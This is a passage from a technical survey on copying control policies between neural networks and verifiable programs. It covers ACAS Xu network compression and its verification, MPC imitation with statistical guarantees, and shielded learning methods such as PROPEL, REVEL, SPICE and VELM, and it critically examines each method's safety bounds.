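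If disagreements were independent, a drone's tree and network would agree at all 200 steps with probability 0.979²⁰⁰, or about 1.4%. For a team of five, the probability would be less than one in a billion. Almost every episode would then contain actions that the analysis of the trees did not cover.

However, the disagreements are not independent. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of them occurred when a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% when another drone was within two cells. They think this is why the safety results agree so closely. But that 7% amounts to about 1.5 disagreements per full-length episode for a team of five. Most of these must be harmless, since collisions are rare in simulation, but we could not have learned that from the fidelity score alone.

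### An error budget that exceeds its limit

Seven drones form 21 pairs, and the model puts their total collision probability at 0.41%. Farooq and Iqbal allow for an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points in all. This error alone exceeds the 1% limit and would bring the total to 2.09%, though they write that the total stays well below the limit. With five drones, which form ten pairs, the total would be 0.3% plus 0.8 points, or 1.1%, which is still over the limit.

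The figure of 0.08 is the change in the collision result when the data behind the estimates was halved. The paper describes this as a change in the overall collision probability, so multiplying it by the number of pairs probably overstates the error. But one observed change does not bound the error in the estimates, so the budget would not prove anything even if the total were below 1%.

As a remedy, they suggest replacing each estimated probability with a 99% confidence interval and having PRISM compute the worst case over all the intervals. They expect this to raise the collision bound for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%. They assume the intervals will be between 0.03 and 0.05 wide, but the median situation has only 87 samples. With that many samples, their method gives an interval from 0 to 0.059 even for an event that never occurred, and most other intervals are wider. The bound could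 therefore be higher than they expect.

Such intervals would also be weaker than the limits that Bacci and Parker compute, because a confidence interval limits only the average over all the states in a situation. Suppose a network always steers a drone into its neighbour in one state out of a hundred and never does so in the others. The average crash probability is 1%, but a drone that starts in the bad state will certainly crash, so a sound abstraction would have to allow for a probability of 1.

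### What simulation adds

The simulation is better evidence of the average collision rate than the tree model because it measures the networks directly. They collided in about 20 of the 10,000 episodes, which puts their collision rate between roughly 0.1% and 0.3% with 95% confidence. This estimate does not depend on the trees or on the model of the other drones, but it does depend on the simulator and on how the episodes start.

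Simulation is less useful for very rare events, since even 10,000 episodes without a collision would be consistent with a true collision rate as high as about 0.03%. It also cannot cover every starting arrangement. Five drones on 400 cells have about 10 trillion of them, and 10,000 episodes cover about one in a billion. Farooq and Iqbal warn that the drones could be less safe if they start in a cluster or next to the boundary.

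The tree model can help engineers choose which starting arrangements to simulate, because PRISM can analyse it under a different distribution of starts without new trees. If the model predicts many collisions from one arrangement, engineers can run the networks from there. Any collision in that run is a real failure of the networks in the simulator, even if the trees match them poorly.

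## Networks trained to imitate verified programs and controllers

Engineers also copy policies in the other direction, from a program or control law they trust to a network, usually because the original needs too much memory or takes too long to run. Some also want to train the network further, although each update produces a new policy that earlier proofs don't cover. If the original has a proof, it applies to the network only where the network's error stays within the proof's margin. Engineers therefore either design the original with a large enough margin or prove the property again for the network.

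### ACAS Xu: a table compressed into networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it chooses one of five advisories: a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", which orders no turn. Its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process and computed a score for every advisory in every situation. The resulting table, described in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018), has seven input variables, 120 million grid points and 600 million scores. Even after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180, it was over 2 GB, while older certified aircraft computers need something below about 120 MB.

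People trusted the table, but nobody had proved that it prevents collisions. The method behind it, dynamic programming, finds the policy with the best average result under the model, apart from errors due to the grid. In 1.5 million simulated encounters with noisy sensors, the table's rate of near mid-air collisions was about 1.5 in 10,000. (A near mid-air collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.)

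Julian and colleagues first trained a single network of about 600,000 parameters (2.4 MB). The scores of the best and second-best advisories are often close, so a small error can change which one is chosen. Trained with ordinary squared error, the network reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72–74% of the time. A loss that penalises underrating the best advisory and overrating the others raised this to 90–94%. Across all grid points, the network's advisory differed from the table's at 2.02%, or about 2.4 million points, while decision trees of up to 100 MB differed at more than 6%.

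In simulation, the network had fewer near collisions than the table, about 1.3 in 10,000. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network interpolating smoothly between grid points, while the table uses the nearest one. But the network took 50 times as long to run, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Only one of these has to run at a time.

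The small networks were as fast as the table but initially less safe, with 1.85 near collisions in 10,000 compared with 1.47 for an updated table. One cause was a penalty in the table that jumps at the edge of a band of states, which continuous networks reproduce badly. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and had ordinary code add it to the networks' outputs, so the finished system is part network and part program. After this change and another to the training, the rate fell to 1.45.

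### What was proved about single decisions

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of the 45 networks. Their solver extends the simplex method, which solves systems of linear constraints by repeatedly adjusting variables that are out of bounds. It lets a ReLU unit temporarily break the rule that its output is max(0, input), then repairs it. Only when a unit has needed five repairs does the solver split the problem into an active and an inactive case. Each network has 300 units, but splitting on about 10% of them often settled all the rest. These are five of the properties:

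| Situation and required output | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Holds for all | 7.8 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score of "clear of conflict" below a threshold | 45 | Holds for 41, undecided for 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Holds | 5.4 hours |
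| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Undecided | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |

For the last property, the solver found an input on which the network contradicts the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues say that retraining will address it. They also warn that the solver's results are not strictly guaranteed because it uses rounded arithmetic.

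Each property concerns a single decision by one network. A network that outputs a turn command whenever an intruder is ahead can still do so too late, or reverse the turn a second later.

### Collisions in the closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft. They made the task easy by assuming that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory immediately.

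Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network, which leaves finitely many inputs to check. It then works backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all possible collision states into about 1.27 million pieces.
2. For each piece, compute exactly which states could have led there one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those states, and keep the states where they issue the advisory that leads to the collision.
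4. Repeat until no states remain, or until the path reaches a start outside the system's range of 60,760 feet.
5. If it reaches such a start, replay the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If they avoid the collision, use a finer grid.

Bak and Tran usually found a real collision within a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path and would not have collided without the system, but the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180° to 180°. These angles describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

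Compression may not have caused all the collisions, because Bak and Tran tested only the networks, not the table. In one case, a slow aircraft received a turn advisory as soon as the intruder came into range and still could not avoid a collision. The table might also fail in that case if it has the same range limit.

They proved safety for one part of the operating range. When the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the system with rounding has no near collisions at any of the one-second checks. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It does not apply to the networks without rounding, so an engineer who wants the guarantee must also deploy the rounding step. The policy then behaves like a large lookup table again, except that the networks compute each entry when it is needed. At 964 feet per second, just below this range, they found a case in which the original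 networks lead to a collision.

Random simulation would probably have missed that collision. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters in which the aircraft's heights converge, and the aircraft was flying no faster than 343 feet per second in any of the resulting collisions.

### Designing the teacher to tolerate a copy

At each step, model predictive control (MPC) finds the best sequence of actions for the next N steps within given limits on states and actions. It applies the first action, then plans again from the new state. Control theorists can prove that a well-designed MPC controller respects the limits and brings the system to its target.

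*Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues, 2018) studies a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables. One step of the model lasts 0.1 seconds, but computing a 180-step plan took 0.71 seconds on average. A network that imitates the planner took 3 milliseconds.

The network's tolerated error is chosen before the teacher, a planner, is built. The action is the coolant flow, which can range from 0 to 2, and the tolerated error is η = 0.0051. To leave room for this error, the planner has to obey tighter limits than the real ones. These limits tighten with each step of the plan because early errors can accumulate. With the paper's constants, the planner sets aside about 27% of the allowed state range by the last step, although the tolerated error is only about 0.26% of the action range.

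Any controller whose action always stays within η of the planner's provably keeps the reactor within its limits and brings it to a small region around the target. If η is small enough, a simple linear controller can take over in that region and bring the reactor to the target.

Whether a network can meet the bound depends on how the limits tighten. An older design assumes that deviations grow as fast as the equations allow, and Hertneck and colleagues calculate that it would tolerate an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ for this reactor. Their own design accounts for feedback, which can pull neighbouring trajectories together.

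### How many test runs are enough?

The remaining step is to show that the network's error stays within η. Hertneck and colleagues trained the network on 1.6 million solved planning problems and tested it on complete runs. Each run starts from a random allowed state and ends when the reactor enters the region where the linear controller can take over. A run passes if the network's output is within η of the planner's at every step.

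Let μ be the true share of starts that pass and p the number of runs. Hoeffding's inequality states that the observed share differs from μ by at least ε with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2pε²). Setting this probability to δ and solving for ε gives a lower limit on μ. With δ = 0.01, 34,980 runs and an observed pass rate of 99.87%, the calculation is

```
lower limit = 0.9987 - sqrt( ln(2/δ) / (2*p) )
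            = 0.9987 - sqrt( 5.298 / 69,960 )
            = 0.9987 - 0.0087
            = 0.99
```

With 99% confidence, the network satisfies the theorem's condition from at least 99% of starting points. About 45 of the runs failed the test. The procedure, including producing the training data, took roughly 500 hours on a four-core computer.

Hoeffding's inequality makes stricter requirements very expensive, because a limit ten times tighter needs a hundred times as many runs. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, use the empirical Bernstein inequality instead, which takes the observed variance into account. When nearly every run passes, the variance is tiny. The standard forms of the two inequalities require these numbers of runs at 99% confidence, if every run passes:

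| Share of starts that must pass | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 26,492 | 1,238 |
| 99.9% | 2.6 million | 12,364 |
| 99.9999% | 2.6 trillion | 12.4 million |

For the reactor's 34,980 runs, the Bernstein form would raise the lower limit from 99% to about 99.8%.

### What a statistical bound leaves open

The result allows up to 1% of starts to fail and doesn't identify which ones. A failure means that the network's error exceeded η at some step. The reactor may still have stayed within its limits, but the theorem no longer applies to that run. If 1% of starts fail and a plant starts 100 times from independent random states, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

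The percentage also depends on how the starting states are chosen. Hertneck and colleagues draw them uniformly from the allowed states. The bound would still be correct for an operator who always starts the reactor in the same way, even though every one of those starts could fall in the bad 1%.

The true confidence is also somewhat below the stated 99% unless it is corrected for repeated testing. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance, but if the test fails, the procedure adds more runs and tests again until it passes or reaches a maximum. This gives a bad network more chances to pass. The conclusion is probably still right, because the Bernstein calculation leaves a large margin.

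The test runs use the same equations as the planner, so any difference between those equations and the real reactor's behavior would also use up part of the margin.

### Bounding the error without sampling runs

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) replaces the statistical test with a proof. It bounds the error between samples as described earlier, using limits on how fast the planner's and the network's actions can change. The guarantee has no failure probability, but it requires knowing these limits and collecting dense enough data. The example is a simulated reactor with four state variables.

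They also tighten the planner's limits in the more pessimistic way, which assumes that a deviation may grow by a factor L at every step. After n steps, the limits must allow for (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) times the effect of a single error. For L = 1.1, this factor is 16 after 10 steps and about 280 million after 180. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that with a long horizon, the tightened limits may leave the planner with no feasible plan. Yu and colleagues tighten their limits in a similar way.

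Another option is to train a network first and then verify its error over the whole region. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) does this for a network with three hidden layers of eight units each and 177 parameters. Once the error bound is verified, the theorem guarantees that the system converges to a small set around the target. In 60 simulated runs starting near the edge of the region, the system reached the target itself.

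A continuous network cannot closely copy a controller whose action jumps. The tree for the cart on the rail switches from 0 to −0.5 at x = 0.5. Any continuous function must pass through the values in between, so its error near the switch reaches at least 0.25. The cart's safety proof tolerates an error of 0.5, so this unavoidable error does not break it. But if a program's action jumps by more than twice the error its proof tolerates, closeness alone cannot extend the proof to a continuous network. One would have to check directly whether the network's actions meet the proof's conditions, or leave the jump in ordinary code, as Julian and colleagues did with the penalty.

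### When small errors grow exponentially

Hertneck and colleagues can query their planner at any state. A student trained only on recordings of the teacher's runs can do much worse, even if the teacher and the system are both stable.

Suppose a vehicle's sideways deviation z follows z' = 0.5z + a. With no action, z halves at every step. The teacher uses a = −0.3z, which shrinks z even faster, and every recorded run starts at z = 0 and stays there. These runs contain no information about how the teacher responds when z is not zero. A student might learn a = 0.6z + 0.001, which is off by only 0.001 on all the training data. When it runs on its own, the deviation follows

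```
z' = 1.1*z + 0.001
```

and reaches 1.16 after 50 steps and 138 after 100. A student with the same constant error but the teacher's response to z would settle at 0.00125.

A cautious student could avoid the problem here by never responding to z, but Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that avoiding it is not always possible, even when the effects of disturbances die out exponentially and the teacher is smooth and deterministic. For some such systems, if the student is also smooth and deterministic, learns only from the teacher's runs, and acts only on the current state, its error in operation exceeds its error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

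This is consistent with Foster and colleagues' result that the horizon can drop out of the bound. That result depends on the probability that student and teacher ever disagree. With continuous actions, they almost always differ slightly, so that probability is close to one and the bound is vacuous.

The theorem's assumptions suggest several remedies. One is to collect more varied data, for example by disturbing the teacher during its runs so that it has to correct deviations. Another is to have the student commit to several actions at a time, which gives the stable system time to reduce a deviation before the student can respond to it wrongly. Students that are non-smooth, or that choose actions at random in a way that depends strongly on the state, can also fall outside the theorem.

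When the teacher is a program, the simplest remedy is to query it at states off its usual path. Hertneck and colleagues' training grid covers all the allowed states, so the training data include the planner's responses to deviations in every direction.

### Proving the property again for the network

If the teacher has no proof or the network is not close enough, one can try to verify the network and its environment directly. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools for this on 12 tasks. The tools compute outer bounds on all the states the system can reach over a limited time. Here are some of the results for three of them, with computing times where the tool proved the property:

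| Task | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Wheeled vehicle | 4 | 10 s | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Rotating body | 6 | 3 s | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s | Undecided | 67 s | 14 min |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | Undecided |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violated | Violated | Violated |
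| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Undecided | No result | Undecided |

The networks for the wheeled vehicle, rotating body, double pendulum and airplane all imitate other controllers. The airplane's network breaks its safety limits within 0.7 seconds from one corner of the starting set. A second network for the double pendulum, labelled "more robust", also fails, though it has to meet narrower limits than the one in the table. Sasaki and colleagues give no results for the controllers that were imitated, so those may have the same faults.

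Tools can now verify systems with twelve state variables, but the proofs cover a few seconds and often a very small set of starting states. Each of the rotating body's six variables starts in an interval 0.01 wide. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only after the researchers made each of its six starting intervals 100 times narrower, which reduces the volume of the starting set by a factor of a trillion.

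Long runs with frequent decisions are especially hard to verify, because each decision can add to the error in the bounds. A cart-pole controller that acts every 0.02 seconds makes 500 decisions in ten seconds. CORA verified it in 227 seconds, but only after the researchers cut each starting interval to 40% of its width, which left 2.6% of the original starting volume. The docking task is still unsolved, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its nonlinear safety condition.

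The networks have at most about a thousand units and five hidden layers. Other tools can analyse larger networks without an environment. The closed-loop tools proved or refuted essentially the same properties as in 2025, although JuliaReach became up to about three times faster on some tasks.

### Does a smaller network help?

Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *MAGNets*, distil a large network into several tiny ones to make it easier to verify. They give the original a narrow layer just before its output and train a separate network, with at most 16 units, to reproduce each value in that layer. Linear formulas then turn those values into scores for the actions. They also used DAgger to train a single network of the same size as one of the tiny ones. The average returns were:

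| Task | Original network | Several tiny networks | One tiny network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 97 |
| Two-legged walker | 294 | 281 | −14 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,807 | 4,570 | −92 |
| Lunar landing | 280 | 260 | 247 |
| Acrobot | −62 | −77 | −70 |

The comparison between the last two columns is uneven because a group usually has several times as many units as the single network. But on average, the groups had about nine times fewer parameters than the originals.

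To verify a group, Dey and colleagues divide the state space into boxes and compute which actions are possible in each. For MountainCar, which has two state variables, they used 252 boxes, and some boxes still allowed more than one action. Their largest task has 376 variables, so even halving the range of each would give 2³⁷⁶ boxes, however small the networks are. The result covers only single decisions, as do Katz and colleagues' properties.

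The way a network is trained can matter more for verification than its size. In one task from Sasaki and colleagues' report, a robot drives around an obstacle using either of two networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the second was trained on sets of nearby states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach could not verify the first but verified the second in 8 seconds.

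## Alternating between programs and networks during training

Copying a policy only once limits the student to what the teacher learned, so lift-and-project learning copies repeatedly in both directions between a program and a neural network. It adds a neural part to the program, improves the combination with gradient methods, synthesises a new program that imitates the result, and starts again from that program. PROPEL uses this cycle to find programs with better returns, but it gives no safety guarantee. REVEL adds a shield, and every policy it runs during training is provably safe under a given model of the environment.

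### Why repeated copying can help

Suppose a policy has to choose a number p in one situation and a number q in another, and its cost is

```
cost = (p - 1)² + 9*q²
```

A network can have different values for p and q, so training brings it to p = 1 and q = 0, where the cost is zero. A program has to use the same number x in both situations. The program closest to the trained network has x = 0.5 and a cost of 2.5, while the best program has x = 0.1 and a cost of 0.9. The difference of 1.6 is the part of the distillation gap that comes from choosing the program to imitate the network instead of to maximize return.

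Lift-and-project can start from x = 0.5. It lets p and q vary separately, takes one small gradient step, and returns to the closest program, whose x is the average of p and q. With a step size of 0.05, the step gives p = 0.55 and q = 0.05, so x becomes 0.3. The next three rounds give x = 0.2, 0.15 and 0.125, and x approaches 0.1.

The steps have to be small, because if the network trained until its cost reached zero in every round, each projection would give x = 0.5 again.

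### How PROPEL works

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to whole policies. PROPEL adds the outputs of a program π and a network f:

```
h(s) = π(s) + λ*f(s)
```

The number λ, between 0 and 1, limits the network's influence. Each round has three steps:

1. Lift: attach a new network to the current program.
2. Update: hold the program fixed and train the network by reinforcement learning, so that the cost of the combined policy h falls.
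3. Project: synthesise a program that imitates h. As in DAgger, h labels the states that the new program visits.

Only the network needs gradients, so the program can contain "if" statements and other non-differentiable parts. For the third step, PROPEL can use NDPS's search to produce programs built from PID controllers, or VIPER's method to produce trees. On their own, NDPS and VIPER each correspond to a single projection from a fixed network.

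### What the regret bound promises

The theory treats PROPEL as functional mirror descent. Mirror descent takes a gradient step in a large space and then returns to the nearest point of an allowed set. Here each point is a whole policy, and the allowed set contains the programs. Verma and colleagues prove that, in expectation,

```
average of J(π_1), ..., J(π_T)  -  J(π*)  =  O( σ*sqrt(1/T + ε) + β )
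```

- J is the expected discounted cost of a policy.
- π_t is the program after round t, and T is the number of rounds.
- π* is the best program in the language.
- σ² limits the variance of the gradient estimates, which come from sampled runs.
- ε limits the projection error, the distance between the program that the search finds and the closest program that exists.
- β limits the bias of the gradient estimates, their average error.

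The O notation hides constants, such as the largest distance between two programs in the class. With σ = 1, β = 0 and a hidden constant of 1, a projection error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.14 after 100 rounds, which approaches 0.1 as the number of rounds grows. Halving that limit requires reducing the projection error to a quarter of its size. The projection errors do not build up from round to round, but in the worst case σ can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

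The bound compares PROPEL's programs with the best program, and a network may be much better than both. It also covers the average of all T programs, whereas PROPEL returns the last one, which may be worse than the average. Because J is an expected cost, a program with a cost close to that of π* can still crash from rare starting states.

A second version of the bound accounts for PROPEL training only the neural part, which has weight λ. It is O(λσ√(1/T + ε) + λ²L²), where L limits how fast the gradient of the cost changes between policies. This short form is misleading for small λ because it leaves out a term that grows as λ shrinks, and the learning rate behind it grows too. Read literally, the bound is best at λ = 0, where the network has no influence and the program can never improve.

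### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that the cost is convex in policy space, which means that averaging two policies never gives a higher cost than the average of their costs. Many control tasks violate this. Suppose a robot has to cross a square from one corner to the opposite corner, with an obstacle in the middle. It can go round either side. If we average two mirror-image policies, one for each side, the robot moves along the diagonal and either hits the obstacle or stops in front of it. If the cost penalises collisions and delays, the average policy is worse than both originals.

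The set of programs must also be convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two of its programs. A blend of two short programs with different "if" conditions usually needs a longer program. Verma and colleagues note that allowing policies that choose between programs at random can make the set convex. However, PROPEL returns a single program, so the theorem explains why the method might work but doesn't guarantee the result of a particular run.

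### Racing results

The main experiments use the TORCS racing simulator, with 25 training runs on each of five tracks. PROPEL starts from a slow, hand-written PID controller. The neural policies come from DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions. Each entry below gives the median lap time in seconds, followed by the share of runs that crashed. "None" means more than half of the runs crashed.

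| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written controller | 312.9 / 0 | 322.6 / 0 | 244.2 / 0 | 340.3 / 0 | 402.9 / 0 |
| Network | 78.8 / 0.24 | 89.7 / 0.28 | 101.1 / 0.40 | None / 0.68 | None / 0.92 |
| NDPS | 108.3 / 0.24 | 126.8 / 0.28 | 163.3 / 0.40 | None / 0.68 | None / 0.92 |
| VIPER | 83.6 / 0.24 | 87.5 / 0.28 | 110.6 / 0.40 | None / 0.68 | None / 0.92 |
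| PROPEL, programs | 93.7 / 0.04 | 119.2 / 0.04 | 147.3 / 0.12 | 124.6 / 0.16 | 256.6 / 0.16 |
| PROPEL, trees | 78.3 / 0.04 | 79.4 / 0.04 | 109.8 / 0.16 | 118.8 / 0.24 | 236.0 / 0.36 |
| PROPEL, programs, starting from the network | 97.8 / 0.12 | 108.1 / 0.08 | 140.5 / 0.48 | None / 0.68 | None / 0.92 |

On G-Track, one of PROPEL's 25 programs crashed, compared with six from NDPS. PROPEL's programs were also faster than those from NDPS on every track, and its trees were faster than VIPER's.

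The comparison favours PROPEL, which started from a hand-written controller that never crashed, while NDPS and VIPER had to copy networks that often did. The last row shows PROPEL without this advantage. Its programs were still faster than those from NDPS on the first three tracks, so the repeated rounds seem to improve lap times. On the two hardest tracks, they crashed exactly as often as the one-shot copies, which suggests that PROPEL's success there depended on the hand-written controller.

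The programs also transferred better to new tracks. When tested on a track they hadn't been trained on, PROPEL's programs usually completed a lap in 10 of the 20 pairings of training and test tracks, and the networks usually did so in 2.

On two simpler tasks, where the networks learned reliably, PROPEL closed most of the distillation gap. On MountainCar, its programs scored 95.6, compared with 67.0 for NDPS and 97.2 for the network. On a pendulum task, they scored −188, compared with −436 for NDPS and −133 for the network.

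The hand-written controller never crashed, but some of the policies that PROPEL developed from it did, including nine of the 25 trees on Alpine-2. Nothing in PROPEL preserves the safety of the program it starts from. Z3 proved a smoothness property for one program in 0.49 seconds, but this property, like the one for NDPS, applies only to the program itself.

### REVEL keeps a proof in every round

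Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, build on PROPEL but change how the program and the network combine. A REVEL policy has a program g, an inductive invariant φ that proves g safe, and a network f. It also uses a worst-case model, which gives for each state s and action a the set P#(s, a) of all next states that could occur. The policy is

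```
if every state in P#(s, f(s)) is in φ:  use f(s)
else:                                   use g(s)
```

This is a shield, so the system stays in φ whichever branch chooses the action. In PROPEL's sum, by contrast, the network changes every action and could push the system out of φ. REVEL starts from a hand-written g with a proof, then repeats these steps:

- Lift: train a network to imitate g, and use it as f. If the imitation is poor, the policy may perform badly, but g and φ are unchanged, so the safety proof still applies.
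- Update: improve f with gradient steps. These change only the weights of the network, and the proof does not depend on them.
- Project: synthesise a new program g′ that imitates the whole policy, and prove g′ safe with a new invariant φ′. Replace g and φ once this proof is complete.

REVEL never verifies a network. It uses imitation to copy behaviour from the program to the network and back, but neither copy is guaranteed to be accurate. REVEL constructs a new proof for each new program instead of transferring the old one.

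The new invariant may leave out some states that the old one contained, so the replacement might not be safe in the middle of a run. It is safe between episodes, when the system returns to a starting state.

Replacing the program also gives the network more freedom. If the first program is very cautious, its invariant may exclude states that the network could visit safely. A program that imitates the improved policy is more likely to have an invariant that contains those states.

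### Searching only among safe programs

REVEL's programs are piecewise-linear controllers. To project a policy onto a program, the method picks one of the program's regions, splits it with a plane, and fits a provably safe linear controller to each part. It keeps the split if the new program imitates the policy more closely.

The fitting step adjusts the controller's coefficients. REVEL marks out a box around the current coefficients, somewhat larger than one gradient step, then searches it for unsafe controllers and trims them away until abstract interpretation proves that every remaining controller is safe. Abstract interpretation follows sets of states through the controller and the environment model, always over-approximating those sets. REVEL then takes a gradient step towards the policy it is imitating. If this step leaves the box, REVEL moves the coefficients back to the nearest point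 inside.

Take the earlier system s′ = 1.1s + a, now with wind that can shift s by up to 0.3 per step, and the program a = −ks. From any state between −1 and 1, the next state has a size of at most |1.1 − k| + 0.3. The program therefore keeps the system in that interval if k is between 0.4 and 1.8. Suppose the current program has k = 0.6 and the network behaves like k = 0.2, which would be unsafe as a program. The search might proceed as follows:

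1. The verifier proves every k from 0.5 to 0.7 safe. The gradient step leads to 0.45, so the method moves k back to 0.5.
2. The verifier proves every k from 0.4 to 0.6 safe. The next step ends at 0.4.
3. Below 0.4 the verifier finds unsafe controllers and trims them away, so k stays at 0.4.

The result is the safe program closest to the network. With more coefficients, the search may return a safe program that is not the closest. Because each box only has to contain one gradient step, REVEL does not have to compute the full set of safe programs.

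### The cost of using the shield

REVEL's regret bound has one more term than PROPEL's:

```
O( σ*sqrt(1/T + ε) + β + L_J*ζ )
```

Here ζ bounds the probability that the shield replaces the network's action, and L_J bounds how fast the gradient of the cost changes between policies. When the program acts, the network's output has no effect, so the network learns nothing from that step. The more often this happens, the less accurate the gradient is.

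The published proof underestimates this effect. It bounds a covariance by a constant and then drops the constant from the result. A tighter bound on the covariance leaves an additional term proportional to √ζ. If the shield acts on 1% of steps, ζ is 0.01 and √ζ is 0.1, which is ten times as large.

The bound relies on the same convexity assumption as PROPEL's, even though one of REVEL's test tasks is the robot with an obstacle in its way. The bound also applies only to the programs g, while REVEL returns the combination of program, invariant and network.

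### Ten benchmarks

Anderson and colleagues compare REVEL with three alternatives on ten control tasks: DDPG with a penalty for unsafe states; constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which tries to keep the expected number of violations below a limit; and a version of REVEL that never updates its initial shield.

REVEL's cost was lower than DDPG's or about the same on seven of the ten tasks. REVEL beat CPO on four tasks and was slightly worse on two. It beat the fixed shield on four, two by a wide margin. In the obstacle task, the robot with the fixed shield swerved when the shield took over, while REVEL's robot followed a smooth path.

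DDPG and CPO each violated the safety requirement on eight of the ten tasks. The table shows six tasks, with the average number of violations per training run and the share of REVEL's training time that went into new shields:

| Task | Violations, DDPG | Violations, CPO | REVEL's time on shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0 | 3.6 | 74% |
| Noisy road | 1,130 | 8,526 | 93% |
| Obstacle in the way | 96 | 119 | 83% |
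| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 8% |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 5% |
| Car racing | 4,956 | 22 | 79% |

REVEL's proofs rule out such violations under the worst-case model, but they take a long time. In a two-dimensional version of the noisy road, computing five shields took about seven hours, while training the network took 16 minutes. Verifying the networks instead would have been even slower, because the tools of the time could not verify even one within half an hour.

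The safety property in these experiments is also weaker than you would expect from the invariant argument. From any state in φ, the policy is proven to stay safe only for a fixed number of steps.

### When the model has to be learned

REVEL's main limitation is that its worst-case model never changes. The researchers wrote this model by hand for each task, using linear upper and lower bounds for functions such as sines. If the model is too conservative, the shield keeps blocking safe actions no matter how much data the system collects.

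*Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) introduced SPICE, which learns the model during training. At each step it approximates the learned model with linear equations and an error range. It then works backwards from the safety requirement to find which sequences of the next few actions are safe. If the network proposes an unsafe action, SPICE substitutes the closest action that begins a safe sequence.

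Suppose a car has a speed of 0.9 and must not exceed 1. An acceleration of a adds 0.1a to the speed at each step, and noise can add another 0.01. If SPICE looked only one step ahead, it would allow an acceleration of up to 0.9. When it looks two steps ahead and the car cannot brake, it allows at most 0.8, because the noise could add 0.01 twice.

SPICE guarantees that the state after i steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ_M)^i, provided the model's error exceeds the assumed range with probability at most δ_M at each step. With δ_M = 0.001, this bound is 99.5% after five steps. The theorem covers only the short horizon over which SPICE plans. Even if the formula held for a run of 200 steps, the bound would be 82%. The first policy has no guarantee because there is no model yet when it runs. The regret bound also gains terms for the model's error and for the difference between the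 policy that collected the data and the policy in training.

On REVEL's ten tasks, CPO had on average 9.5 times as many violations as SPICE. In one obstacle task, SPICE had 2 and CPO had 708. But SPICE had more than 1,000 violations on three tasks. Anderson and colleagues attribute some of these to the linear approximation and the short horizon.

VELM (Wang and Zhu, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*) covers the whole task. Its learned model is a set of readable equations fitted to the data and built from operations such as multiplication and sine. Existing tools can analyse such equations over many more steps than a neural model. In each round, VELM distils the network into a controller with a separate linear formula for every time step. It requires a proof that this controller is safe in the learned model before using it as a shield.

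VELM's proof covers model errors up to the largest one in the data so far, but a later error can be larger. If the model were tested on 10,000 independent transitions, its error on a new transition from the same distribution would exceed the largest test error with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Over 200 steps, the risk could reach 2%. VELM's real risk may be higher, because it measures the error on the data it used to fit the equations, and an improved policy can visit states that are rare in those data. VELM's first policy, like SPICE's, runs without a shield.

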